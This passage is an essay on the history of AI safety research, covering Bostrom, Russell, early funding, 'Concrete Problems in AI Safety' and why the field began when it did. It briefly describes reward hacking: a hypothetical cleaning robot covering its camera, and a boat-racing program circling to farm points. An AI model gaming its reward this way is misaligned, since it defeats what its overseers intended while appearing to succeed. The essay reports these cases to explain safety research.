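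In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the risk seriously. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir of arguing about the subject, the field criticised the book widely and often dismissed it as "philosophy", but it did prompt discussion. Russell was much harder to dismiss, because many of his critics had learned AI from his textbook.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it, and a document by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark listed possible projects. Musk gave $10 million. About 300 teams applied for the first grants, and that summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 of them. The average grant was roughly $190,000, enough to pay for a doctoral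 student or young researcher for a few years. In 2016 Russell founded a centre at Berkeley with $5.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released in June 2016, made the research much easier to begin. They said little about superintelligence and illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot:

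- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: people reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Limited oversight: it has to learn which objects the owner would mind losing, although the owner has time to answer only a few questions.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
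- Changed surroundings: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The vase raises the same problem as Weld and Etzioni's irreplaceable file. By 2016, though, researchers had programs that learned from reward, and could watch those programs go wrong. That December OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it still scored about 20% more than human players. Minsky had worried in 1984 about servants that misunderstand their goals, and now a student could reproduce the problem on a computer.

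The research agenda has lasted. In his "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025", Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on related subjects such as policy, up from 100. Such counts can easily miss professors who spend one day a week on the subject, and many of the people he counted worked for companies. Still, 600 is only about an eighth to a seventh of AAAI's membership in 1996, when AI was a far smaller field.

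### Which explanations fit

The explanation that human-level AI seemed far off fits the timing well, because interest rose soon after machines began to recognize images and speech. But most researchers still did not expect it soon. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the median estimate was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. That is longer than Vinge's forecast, but the research agenda began anyway, because a committed minority could start it without the whole field agreeing about dates.

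Lack of money is another plausible explanation. When donors did offer funding, some 300 teams applied within months, so plenty of researchers must have been willing to do such work. Some of them probably only relabeled what they were already doing, but even that would have led to meetings, papers and students. However, the donors gave because Bostrom, Russell and others had persuaded them. Lack of money therefore explains why the field did not grow sooner, but not why nobody had tried harder to raise funds.

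A lack of workable problems is only part of the explanation, because Weld and Etzioni stated one very clearly in 1994 and hardly anyone took it up. The agenda of 2016 could hardly have spread without several clear problems, but having a clear problem was evidently not enough. Researchers also needed programs that failed in interesting ways without special preparation. The planning programs of 1994 did only what someone had written down, and few people used them.

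Disrepute and tribalism fit the fact that outsiders such as Yudkowsky spoke first and the change came only after a very senior insider agreed with them. But Russell's own example shows that research could begin while denial continued. The Stanford report appeared in the same year as "Concrete Problems", so some researchers were dismissing the danger while others had begun to study it. Russell's history does not fit his explanation very well either. In 1995 he was open to the subject and the whole field read him, but he did not yet understand how control would fail.

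The lack of capable learning programs probably mattered most, because it led to three of the other causes. It made human-level AI look distant, kept the old failed forecasts embarrassing, and left researchers with little to experiment on. This would explain most of the delay until about 2012, but not why almost nobody made even a small effort in 2000, when a few people could have continued Weld and Etzioni's work using ordinary computers. The shortage of money and of insiders who were both convinced and afraid explains that better.

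### Was it reasonable in 2000?

The best defence of the researchers is that nobody in 2000 knew what a human-level machine would look like, so safety work would probably have addressed the wrong kind of machine. Neither Gordon's proofs nor Bringsjord's logic suits today's large neural networks. The Singularity Institute began fifteen years before the open letter, but companies make little use of its early technical work when they train models. Experts had also made confident forecasts that turned out badly wrong. A head of department with one post to fill could reasonably have chosen someone who worked on speech recognition, and trusted that researchers would turn to safety once they knew what kind of system they needed to make safe.

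The warnings largely did produce a research agenda. The field had a list of problems about four years after neural networks began to succeed, well before anyone had built models like those of 2026.

Russell replies that when to start depends on how long the work will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait forty-nine years before looking for a way to deflect it. The comparison is a little unfair, since astronomers would know the asteroid's size and when it would hit, while AI researchers knew neither the scale nor the date of the danger they faced. But uncertainty about the date also means that the danger may come early. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, was still dismissing atomic power the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. Russell accepts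 that AI needed more than one such breakthrough, but in 2017 he judged that five or six years' notice would not be enough to solve the problem of control.

The AAAI panel shows how little warning experts can give. It included some of the world's best AI researchers, who were discussing their field's disappointing pace only three years before that pace changed.

Waiting also delays training new researchers. Suppose ten researchers had started in 2000 and their number had doubled every three years as they taught students. There would have been 320 by 2015, when the first large grants arrived. A field that started with ten in 2015 and grew at the same rate would not reach 320 until 2030. The early results of the group that started in 2000 might have been useless for neural networks, but its members would have been ready to switch, as many researchers in vision and speech did after 2012.

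Some of the work would also have stayed useful after the technology changed. Researchers could have studied how to tell a machine what it must leave alone and when it should stop and ask. These questions are about what people want as much as about any particular program. The first question was in print in 1994 and was still largely unanswered in 2016.

The defence is therefore convincing against Joy's demand that people give up research and against any proposal to redirect the whole field, but weak against a proposal to employ a few people on safety research. A sceptic in 2000 might have given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and the safety research of the day a 10% chance of proving useful if it did. The work would then have had a 1% chance of mattering. If AAAI's members had devoted even 1% of their effort to the problem, the equivalent of 40 or 50 of them would have been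 working on it. By comparison, the 1994 call to arms and its two explicit replies had five authors in total.
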